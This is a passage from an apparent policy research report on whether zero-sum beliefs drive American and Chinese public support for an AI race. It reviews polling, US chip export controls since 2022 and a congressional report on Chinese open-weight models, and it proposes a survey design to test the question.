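Competition with the United States received the highest rating of all, and 79% of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development. Someone who fears a rival more than an accident has a reason to put speed before safety. However, respondents generally saw trade between the two countries as mutually beneficial, the opposite of a zero-sum belief. More international cooperation in scientific research was one of their most popular choices for how China should open up further to the world.

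Other surveys found a similar combination of hostility and interest in cooperation. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) found mostly negative views of the United States among 2,506 Chinese people surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Yet 71% of Chinese respondents said trade with the United States did more to strengthen their country's security than to weaken it, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*. That result is about trade, and as with the American trade experiments, people may think differently about AI.

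In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. Most of those who disagreed probably thought that both countries would be safer if they worked together, but a student who expected AI to be dangerous whatever the two countries did would presumably also have disagreed.

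The students were less keen on stopping AI development. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In the 2023 American polls that Corvino and Li cite, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. One reason may be that 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries most optimistic about AI. If Chinese citizens want rapid progress, hope for the technology may be as important a reason as rivalry.

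#### The limits of polling in China

Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticize their government's policies, even in an anonymous survey. The students Corvino and Li surveyed had to give their IDs for the messaging app WeChat to get paid. The researchers warn that the students' support for cooperation and regulation matches what the government prefers. But they also note that support for regulation is high in the United States, where people have less to fear from disagreeing, so the students' support for it could be sincere.

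This may be less of a problem in the seven-country study, because a choice between two schemes that differ in several ways reveals little about a person's politics. But Chinese respondents' preference for national rules written by the government matches official policy, and the study can't separate agreement with that policy from caution about opposing it.

The samples also have weaknesses. Students at two elite universities can't represent the Chinese public, though some of them may later make China's policy. The Tsinghua centre matched its sample to the census by sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, but it surveyed people online, and those who answer online surveys may differ from those who don't. Public First did not survey people in China.

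Opinion of the United States can also change quickly. The Chicago Council was conducting its survey when the US and Chinese governments made a trade announcement on 12 May 2025. The share of respondents who said trade with the United States was good for China's security rose from 68% before the announcement to 74% after it.

These surveys also used different questions from the American ones. Researchers have asked Americans whether they would accept stricter rules if China might take the lead. To compare the two publics, they would have to ask Chinese citizens the same question about the United States possibly keeping its lead.

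## Do zero-sum beliefs explain support for racing in AI?

No published study appears to have measured zero-sum beliefs and support for an AI race in the same people, so nobody can yet say how much of that support comes from zero-sum beliefs. Chinoy and colleagues measured zero-sum beliefs in about 20,400 Americans but did not report their views on AI, and pollsters who ask about AI do not ask whether China's gains are America's losses. AI surveys do contain evidence about other reasons for wanting to race, which a direct test would have to rule out.

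### What RAND's survey found

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by RAND, an American research institute, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). In March and April 2025, 2,000 American adults rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and how concerned they would be if China were the leader. On each question, 72% answered 6 or more, and more than a third answered 10.

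Ratings on the two questions had a correlation of 0.56, so the answers to one account for only about 31% of the variation in the other. If the attitudes behind the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of respondents answered 6 or more to one question and less than 6 to the other. The ratings would be more alike if everyone saw AI as a contest that either the United States or China must win, because the two questions would then amount to nearly the same thing. An engineer might want American companies to lead because of the jobs, without caring who would lead otherwise. Someone who fears the Chinese government might be just as happy for Europe to lead as the United States.

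The two attitudes may be more strongly related than the correlation of 0.56 suggests, because people answer single questions inconsistently. If people answered each question twice and their two ratings correlated at 0.7, the correlation between the underlying attitudes would be 0.56/0.7 = 0.8. Even a correlation that high would not prove that people hold zero-sum beliefs, since fear of the Chinese government could produce both answers.

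#### Who should run advanced AI

Respondents also chose who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion. Among the rest, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

These choices don't show that Americans would share control of AI with China. The survey did not say whether China would belong to a multinational partnership, and a public-private partnership could be entirely American. The choices are therefore compatible with wanting to win a race.

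Sargent and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the two attitudes to leadership relate to these choices. Each number in the table is the change in the log odds of choosing that answer instead of "none of the above" for each extra point on the 0-to-10 scale. The regression controls for the other attitude, age, income, sex and how important people think it is to monitor AI.

| Most trusted to run advanced AI | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
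|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| Private firms | 0.172 | 0.108 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.250 | 0.044 |
| Multinational partnership | 0.162 | −0.046 |
| A foreign government | 0.242 | 0.113 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.267 | 0.000 |

For example, each extra point people give to the importance of US leadership raises their odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 26% (*e*^0.231 ≈ 1.26).

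Every number for US leadership is positive, and none is likely to be due to chance. As Sargent and colleagues note, people who value US leadership are more likely to choose any of the other answers over "none of the above". That includes a foreign government, which is an unlikely choice for someone who wants American dominance. The positive number for a multinational partnership therefore doesn't mean that people who want an American lead especially favour international control.

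Subtracting the number for a multinational partnership from the number for the US government gives 0.231 − 0.162 = 0.069 per point. Going from 0 to 10 on the importance of US leadership so roughly doubles the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership. The published results don't include the standard errors needed to tell whether this difference could be due to chance.

Concern about China makes a bigger difference. The gap is 0.135 + 0.046 = 0.181 per point, so going from 0 to 10 multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about six. Suppose one person chooses the US government for every three who choose the partnership among people with no concern about Chinese leadership. Among otherwise similar people with the highest concern, two would choose the US government for every one who chooses the partnership.

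Worry about China therefore seems to matter more than pride in an American lead when people choose between national and international control. That worry could come from a zero-sum belief, but it could equally come from fear of Chinese weapons or surveillance. It could also reflect party loyalty, which the regression leaves out.

Sargent and colleagues also conclude that people who value monitoring favour multinational control more, even if they see AI as a national competition. The regression doesn't test this, because it estimates a single effect of valuing monitoring for all respondents. To test it, they would have to estimate the effect separately for people with high and low concern about China.

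### Fear of China or hope for the technology

People might want the US to lead in AI because they fear China or because they value the technology. In a companion report on the same survey, RAND compared people by how familiar they said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those more familiar with AI considered US leadership more important, but they were not clearly more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

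RAND's researchers infer that many people want an American lead in order to benefit from a promising technology, whereas worry about China reflects a broader rivalry. The survey found little sign that people who know more about AI worry more about a Chinese lead, as they should if they value an American lead because they better understand AI's military uses.

The evidence is still thin. In RAND's chart, worry about China rises slightly with familiarity, and the researchers don't report testing whether familiarity matters more for one attitude than the other. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, so the measure may partly capture enthusiasm or confidence.

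Other research on familiarity fits RAND's interpretation. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes a study by Horowitz and colleagues in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons. If familiarity mainly increases support for civilian uses, people who want an American lead because they are familiar with AI probably aren't thinking of war.

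Americans also use Chinese technology. RAND notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults say they use TikTok. These users evidently think that they personally can gain from Chinese innovation, though they may still believe that the success of Chinese apps harms the United States.

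### Other explanations for racing preferences

#### Threat perception

Fear of a rival could lead people to favor racing even if they hold no zero-sum beliefs. In Gallup's 2025 survey, support for AI-enabled weapons rose when respondents believed that another country was working on them, and the share of Americans who strongly supported the weapons went from 12% to 25% (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans about developing lethal autonomous weapons and cooperating with other countries to address the risks. *Beyond Killer Robots*, the nine-country study of military AI, cites their work as linking perceived competition to greater support for such weapons.

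However, in the nine-country study, people's trust in China to behave responsibly in the world did not predict their support for military AI in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. The next table shows how support changed with each attitude, with both measured on seven-point scales.

| Attitude (one point higher) | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
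| Hawkish outlook | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Trust in China | −0.01 |

The figure for China comes from a separate analysis. The researchers' question about trust is also only a rough measure of fear, because a person may think the Chinese government is irresponsible but too weak to be dangerous. And if most people in a country distrust China, trust varies too little to explain much about why some support military AI and others don't.

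The result for the international order is more relevant to zero-sum beliefs. The researchers measured confidence in that order partly by asking whether common rules between countries had contributed to greater prosperity worldwide. Agreeing is close to holding a positive-sum belief about relations between states, yet people with more confidence in the order were more supportive of military AI. If zero-sum beliefs were the main source of that support, one would expect these people to be less supportive.

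A tendency to give high ratings to everything could explain part of this result and help explain why belief in AI's risks and belief in its benefits were both associated with support. The respondents were also judging whether military uses of AI were appropriate, which is only one part of a preference for racing.

#### Distrust of Chinese compliance

Many people probably fear that China would cheat on an agreement. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, used parallel surveys in the United States and China to measure trust in organizations involved in governing AI. In each country, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

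Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society, or who supported international cooperation, had more trust in a broad range of organizations, including the rival government. Trust may make people willing to cooperate, or people who want to cooperate may persuade themselves that the other side is trustworthy. Li asked about trust in general, so the results don't show how many people would change their minds about an agreement if inspectors could verify it.

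Supporting military AI doesn't necessarily mean rejecting cooperation either. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation between Americans' support for investing in military AI and their support for cooperating with China.

#### Party

Republicans attach more importance than Democrats to US leadership in AI. A general zero-sum outlook probably doesn't explain this gap, because Chinoy and colleagues found that Democrats score somewhat higher than Republicans on an index of zero-sum beliefs. Republicans could still hold stronger zero-sum beliefs about AI or China in particular.

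This difference between the parties could hide a real link. Suppose that zero-sum beliefs and racing preferences correlate at 0.10 within each party, and that Democrats score 0.2 standard deviations higher on zero-sum beliefs and 0.5 lower on racing. Researchers who ignored party would find a correlation of only about 0.07.

Party may also matter for reasons other than ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study, measured left-right ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Ideology measured this way made no clear difference to the kind of AI regulation people preferred. But people who wanted their country to work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, were more likely to prefer international regulation. American Republicans may therefore differ from Democrats on racing because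 of their views on foreign policy, or because they follow their party's leaders, rather than because of their economic views.

#### National identity

People may want their country to come first in AI because they care about rank, just as they want it to win the most Olympic medals. They may care about rank even if they think a Chinese discovery would make Americans better off.

Researchers can separate national attachment from rivalry by comparing reactions to friendly and competing countries. In a pilot experiment reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a new technology. They randomly varied how advanced the technology was and which kind of country owned it. Higher scores mean more encouragement.

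| Owner of the technology | Average technology | Most advanced technology |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A friendly country | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| A competing country | 2.9 | 2.6 |

For the most advanced technology, support fell by 0.6 when the owner was a friendly foreign country instead of the United States, and by a further 0.3 when it was a competitor. Rivalry can explain only the second drop. A preference for American products, or worry about depending on foreigners, better explains the first. But 199 people are too few for precise estimates, and the difference between friends and competitors could be due to chance. Zhang and Zu planned a full study with 2,200 people in each of the United States and China. Its questions cover restrictions on foreign technology rather than racing, and don't measure zero-sum beliefs.

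#### Perceived AI risk

In the seven-country study, people who saw AI as riskier or less predictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation. In the nine-country study, by contrast, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses.

The same person could therefore favour both strict rules for companies and a well-equipped army. If researchers combined these answers into a single racing score, the two effects could cancel out, and perceived risk would wrongly seem irrelevant.

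### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would measure zero-sum beliefs about AI, racing preferences and the rival explanations in the same people. Researchers could then estimate this regression:

*R* = *a* + *b*₁*Z* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*D* + *b*₄*P* + *b*₅*N* + *b*₆*A* + *b*₇*H* + other characteristics + error

*R* is support for one part of racing, such as putting speed before safety rules. The researchers would repeat the analysis for each of the other parts. The remaining letters stand for the possible explanations:

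| Symbol | Explanation | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* | Zero-sum belief about AI | When China gains from AI, does the United States lose? |
| *T* | Threat perception | How likely is China to use AI to attack or coerce the United States? |
| *D* | Distrust of compliance | Would China keep an agreement to slow AI development? |
| *P* | Party | Which party do you feel closer to? |
| *N* | National identity | How important to you is being American? |
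| *A* | Perceived AI risk | How likely is AI to cause a disaster? |
| *H* | Hope for the technology | How much will AI improve people's lives? |

The other characteristics would include age, sex, education and income. *b*₁ then measures how much more people with stronger zero-sum beliefs support racing than people with weaker ones who share all these other characteristics.

In addition to a question about *Z*, the survey should ask whether American gains hurt China and include a general zero-sum scale. Tolkin found that a general zero-sum index correlates strongly with seeing particular policy areas as zero-sum, so researchers need both AI-specific and general measures to distinguish a belief about AI from a general zero-sum outlook. Researchers could also ask about beliefs several weeks before asking about policies, as Mutz and Kim did for trade, so that people are less likely to match their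 answers.

For *R*, the survey could use the choice Swartz describes between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. It should also include a question about a mutual slowdown with reliable inspections, to separate zero-sum beliefs from fear of cheating.

#### How many people it would need

A study needs more people to detect a weaker correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of *r* at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly (2.8/*r*)² people, or about 780 for a correlation of 0.10 and about 3,100 for 0.05. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 among Democrats and Republicans separately would take about 780 of each.

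RAND's sample of 2,000 was large enough to detect a correlation as small as about 0.06, so adding a few questions to a survey of that size would have given a first answer.

Controls can make a link much weaker and therefore harder to detect. Suppose zero-sum beliefs and racing preferences correlate at 0.30, and threat perception correlates at 0.5 with both. Among people who feel equally threatened, the correlation is:

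(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.07

About 85 people would be enough to detect the original correlation, but detecting what remains would take almost 1,800.

#### What the results would mean

If *b*₁ were clearly positive, and people with zero-sum beliefs also rejected a slowdown with inspections, those beliefs would probably be a reason in their own right that people support racing, though they might be a minor one. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the differences between people, so researchers should compare *b*₁ with the coefficients for threat, hope and the other factors before concluding that zero-sum beliefs explain much.

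If the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for threat perception, the result would be harder to interpret. Fear of China might cause both the zero-sum belief and the wish to race, in which case the belief would have no effect. Or the belief might increase fear of China, which might make people want to race. In that case, controlling for fear would hide the belief's effect, so the researchers should publish the results with and without that control.

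Zero-sum beliefs might also predict support for only some parts of racing. If they predicted opposition to agreements with China but not to domestic safety rules, persuading people that both countries can gain might make a treaty more popular without increasing support for safety rules at home. Zero-sum beliefs might even predict less support for racing, since some people who see life as zero-sum prefer to avoid contests.

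If zero-sum beliefs and support for racing were completely uncorrelated among 3,100 people, even without controls, the true correlation would almost certainly be between -0.05 and 0.05. Zero-sum beliefs would then explain almost none of the differences in support, provided the questions measured them well.

#### Why a survey is not enough

Even a well-controlled correlation can differ from the effect of changing someone's belief. *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) found that fewer people in Britain donated to an international anti-poverty charity when prompted to think of social and economic life as zero-sum. Yet people in the same study who already held zero-sum beliefs expressed more support for redistribution, so the correlation alone might have suggested that the prompt would make people more generous. Part of the contrast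 may come from comparing donations with opinions, since the prompt had no clear effect on what people said they supported.

A direct test for AI should therefore include a survey experiment. One group could read that China's progress in AI takes customers and profits away from American companies, and a second group could read that it also gives Americans cheaper products and new medicines. Both texts should describe the same Chinese military capabilities, and the researchers should check whether the groups end up equally afraid of China. If the groups differed in support for racing but not in fear, the zero-sum belief would be a more likely cause than fear.

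## Who supports export controls, and is the reason zero-sum?

About six in ten Americans support a ban on exporting AI technology to rival countries, but few supporters give a zero-sum reason. In a May 2026 poll, only about 17% of people who wanted to restrict chip sales to China chose the argument that China's gain is America's loss as the most convincing. People can also support export controls to keep chips from China's armed forces, to gain time for safety work, or to have something to trade for concessions.

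### The controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Biden administration cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the aim as keeping advanced computing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. Officials widened the rules a year later. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision within three months and then announced a 15% fee on the sales.

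On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The government would collect 25% of the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), exporters had to show, among other things, that the sales would not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. This condition reflects how competition over chips is close to zero-sum while supply is short.

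Few H200s had reached China by July 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), partly because the Chinese government was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that by August the government was approving imports case by case. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

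In the same week, on 16 November, the US government restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). By 5 December, according to McGuire (2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*), Congress was likely to pass three further measures before the end of the year. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Another would require exporters to track chips abroad, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names supporters from both parties, including the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

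### What the polls found

Three polls put support for a ban at around 60%, and each had a sponsor with an interest in the subject. TIME reported a survey of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Axios reported a survey of 4,005 adults for TechNet, a technology industry group. YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China.

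| Sponsor | Date | What the ban would cover | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024 | Powerful AI models, to potential adversaries such as China | 63% |
| TechNet | November 2024 | AI products, to hostile foreign countries | 62% |
| American Compass | May 2026 | All AI chips, to China | 58% |

The first two questions describe the buyers as adversaries or as hostile, so people who agreed may only have wanted to avoid arming an enemy. TechNet had little reason to inflate its figure, since a ban would reduce some technology companies' sales. American Compass did have a reason, but its question presented arguments on both sides and offered all respondents the compromise of selling China only chips a year or two behind the best. The compromise was chosen by 33% of respondents, while 9% wanted to sell the most advanced chips. Support for a total ban was 67% among Republicans,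 50% among Democrats and 39% among people born after 1996.

American Compass then asked those who wanted a total ban or the compromise which argument for restrictions they found most compelling.

| Argument | People who want a total ban | People who would sell older chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government | 44% | 26% |
| China will steal the technology and then push American companies out | 18% | 29% |
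| The US is in a race, and "Anything we sell to China helps them and hurts us" | 17% | 18% |
| None of these | 21% | 27% |

Only the argument about a race is openly zero-sum. Across the two groups, weighted by size, about 17% chose it and 37% chose the argument about danger. The 17% probably understates how many people hold a zero-sum belief, because respondents could pick only one argument. Someone who thinks any sale hurts America may still find a dangerous dictatorship the more compelling reason. The argument about theft is also partly about Chinese companies gaining at the expense of American ones.

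Some people support restrictions even though they believe AI is positive-sum. A quarter of respondents said that AI is not a race because "everyone benefits from technological progress". Only 9% wanted to sell China the most advanced chips, so at least 16% must have held this belief and still wanted to limit sales.

Most people with the toughest views on China don't want to cut economic ties either. American Compass classed 39% of respondents as "China hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment in the United States and chip exports to China. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, 55% of the hawks wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, while only 24% wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Someone who thought that every Chinese gain was an American loss would have no reason to want more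 cooperation, so most hawks seem to regard chips as a special case. However, some may have trusted Trump to strike a good bargain, or preferred the sound of a "deal" to that of a "hard line".

### Four reasons for controls

Suppose a Chinese hospital wants to buy 1,000 advanced chips to search for cancer drugs, and inspectors can guarantee that nobody will use them for anything else. Whether supporters of export controls would allow the sale depends on why they support the controls.

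| Reason for supporting controls | Allow the sale? | What would make the controls unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying China any gain | No | Nothing, as long as China is a rival |
| Keeping chips from China's armed forces | Yes | Reliable checks on who uses the chips |
| Buying time for safety | Yes | Safe AI, or a slowdown by both countries |
| Bargaining | For a price | A large enough Chinese concession |

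Of the reasons for supporting export controls, only a wish to deny China any gain is zero-sum. However, a person who cares about relative gains might also refuse to let Nvidia sell chips to a Chinese hospital if the hospital would benefit more than Nvidia.

Part of the official aim of export controls in 2022 was to keep chips from China's armed forces. Military advantage is close to zero-sum, but people who support controls for this reason need not think that America loses when Chinese hospitals gain. In American Compass's survey, most generations worried more about China's progress in military AI than in manufacturing. Among baby boomers, the share who were concerned exceeded the share who were not by 77 percentage points for military AI and 54 for manufacturing. Among people born after 1996, the gaps were 36 and 8 points.

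In practice, people who worry about military use may oppose nearly all sales. In the same survey, 70% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, and that anything that helps one can therefore help the other. Someone who believes this would doubt the inspectors' guarantee and might turn the hospital down even without a zero-sum belief about medicine.

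Amodei wants chip controls partly for safety, and many voters may agree with him. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, so a poll by one would be better evidence.

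Bargaining can be a reason to relax controls as well as to impose them. In November 2026, US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the administration was willing to let China have some chips to further other goals. The 25% charge on H200 sales was a similar trade of chips for money.

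### Opponents who also want to win

Many opponents of strict controls also say they want the United States to beat China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* describes a Washington conference at which Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said he measured American success by market share. By that measure, the United States does better when Nvidia sells chips in China. Amodei told the same conference that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", because they might be the country's only remaining advantage.

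Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, also defended the H200 decision, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

A zero-sum belief can lead someone to oppose export controls. Market shares add up to 100%, so if Nvidia gains share in China, its Chinese competitors must lose it. A person who sees AI as a contest for customers may therefore want to sell China as many chips as possible, while a person who sees it as a contest for computing power may want to sell none. A survey that included both might find no correlation between zero-sum beliefs and support for controls, even if the beliefs strongly influenced everyone's views.

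The two sides also disagree about how China would respond to controls. Critics argue that sales to China pay for American research, and that bans encourage China to develop its own chips. Greg Allen, a researcher at a Washington think tank, answered both points in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He argued that China would pursue self-reliance even without controls. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, yet China now dominates their production. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it.

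Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to build its own chip industry, but points out that eagerness doesn't guarantee success. He also quotes the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

Allen tests the critics' logic by imagining that the United States offers to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own, so the sales would not protect the American lead. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who expects China to give up its own industry in return for American products. It is less helpful for judging what the United States would lose by selling chips, because most buyers of AI chips are not militaries, whereas nuclear submarines have only military uses.

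Technopolis News reports that China was already refusing most deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips before Nvidia stopped selling them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia. American hawks opposed the sales because they thought the chips would help China, while Chinese officials limited them to protect China's own chip industry. Both sides could be right if the United States lost some of its lead in computing power and Chinese chipmakers lost customers. The sales would then have harmed both countries, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

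### Would Americans pay to deny China a gain?

The clearest test of a zero-sum motive is whether people would accept a loss to their own country to deny China a gain. Mutz and Kim's trade experiment came close to this, since some Americans preferred policies that destroyed jobs abroad to policies that created them. But the choice between agreements A and D, the earlier example of that preference, didn't require giving up any American jobs.

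Poll respondents can also easily support a chip ban without thinking about its cost. American Compass's question included the argument that American companies might come to lead the Chinese market if they could sell there, but also the reply that China would never let them control it. Respondents who accepted that reply could believe that a ban would cost nothing.

The cost of export controls to the United States is uncertain. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia executive Colette Kress expected no harm to overall revenue because so many other customers were waiting for the company's newer chips. If Kress is right, denying China chips costs the United States little while supply is short, but more once supply catches up with demand.

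A survey could state the cost of blocking a sale by telling respondents that selling chips to Chinese hospitals and shops would bring the United States $10 billion and China $20 billion, with no military use. Suppose a person values a sale at the American gain minus *k* times the Chinese gain, as in the earlier example of a deal on AI. This sale is then worth 10 − 20*k* to them, and they refuse it if *k* is above 1/2. If they would agree once the American gain rose to $15 billion, *k* must be below 3/4. By varying the amounts, researchers could estimate *k*, which is how much American money each person would give up to keep a dollar from China.

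The survey would need two further questions. One would replace China with Japan, to test whether people object to China's gain in particular or to any foreign gain. The other would ask whether respondents believed the figures, because people with zero-sum beliefs might not. Someone who believed the figures and still refused would knowingly be making a sacrifice to hold China back.

### The House report on Chinese models

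Export controls restrict what Americans can sell to China, but some lawmakers also worry about what Americans get from China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) among the companies investigators questioned. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

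The chairs accept that American companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones, but they argue that the gain won't last. They say Chinese developers can charge low prices because the state supports them, and American companies that come to depend on their models may later have to pay more. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

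This is a prediction that a trade that now benefits both countries will eventually benefit China at America's expense. It resembles the Chinese government's worry about relying on Nvidia. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer withholds the next version. The chairs reply that models are harder to trace than equipment, since users can rename them and build them into other products.

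Other complaints in the report do not depend on a zero-sum belief. The chairs accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and people can object to theft no matter who commits it. They also warn that hackers can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions with a hacking tool that, according to public reports, ran on a DeepSeek model. The United States and China both have an interest in preventing such attacks.

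Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is narrower than a complete ban, which would make American companies pay more so that Chinese developers had fewer customers. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme, which could give companies a cheap alternative to Chinese models.

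## Do policymakers see China as more of a threat than the public does, and can they be reassured?

In a December 2022 survey, American policymakers saw a Chinese programme of construction abroad as more threatening than the public did, and none of three reassuring messages clearly lowered threat ratings among policymakers as a group. The programme did not involve AI, and the survey reached only 255 policymakers, but the survey is still useful because most polls about AI cover voters rather than officials.

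### Who saw a threat

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) tested the common claim that Americans of all kinds now agree that China is a threat. They surveyed 1,931 members of the public and about 1,270 foreign policy experts (policymakers, think tank researchers and academics). The policymakers had held senior posts in national security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term, so they represent the executive branch rather than Congress.

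Respondents rated how much they agreed, from 0 to 6, that China's Belt and Road Initiative threatens American interests. China has built railways, ports and pipelines around the world under this programme since 2013. Some American analysts fear that the ports will help the Chinese armed forces.

| Comparison | Difference in average threat rating |
|---|---|
| Policymakers and each of the other three groups | 0.82 to 1.07 higher |
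| Republican and Democratic policymakers | 1.05 higher |
| Republican and Democratic members of the public | 0.28 higher |
| Security experts and other experts at think tanks | about 0.5 higher |
| East Asia experts and other experts | 0.3 to 0.4 lower |

The public, the academics and the think tank researchers were all close to neutral on average. If ratings within each group were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen policymaker would see China as more of a threat than a randomly chosen member of the public would about two times in three. Many policymakers would still be less worried than many members of the public.

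Members of the public who had never heard of the initiative may have picked a number near the middle. But academics who study international relations were also close to neutral, so unfamiliarity with it can't be the whole explanation.

The ratings also don't measure zero-sum beliefs. An official could worry about Chinese warships using a port in Africa and still think the port makes both African and American exporters richer.

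### Three ways to reassure Americans

Lin and Ralston also tested whether Chinese diplomacy could make the initiative seem less threatening. All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about its activities in Africa overstated. A control group read no reason for his claim, and the other respondents each read one of three reasons.

| Message | Wang's reason | Reported effect on threat ratings |
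|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | 0.50 lower among think tank researchers |
| Mutual gains | The initiative is "non-zero-sum", and the United States can benefit by joining in | about 0.53 lower among Republican, security and East Asia experts |
| Fairness | China is only doing what the United States does, and its critics have double standards | about 0.23 higher among policymakers and the public |

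A costly signal is an action that a country with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. If China were lending money to trap African governments in debt and then seize their ports, it would have little reason to forgive the loans. Debt relief is therefore better evidence of good intentions than a speech.

The mutual gains message is the most relevant to zero-sum beliefs because it contradicts one. Among security experts, who were otherwise more worried than their colleagues, it lowered the rating by 0.50. However, Lin and Ralston did not report whether readers came to believe that the initiative was positive-sum. The message also invited the United States to take part, which may have reassured some readers whatever they thought about the gains.

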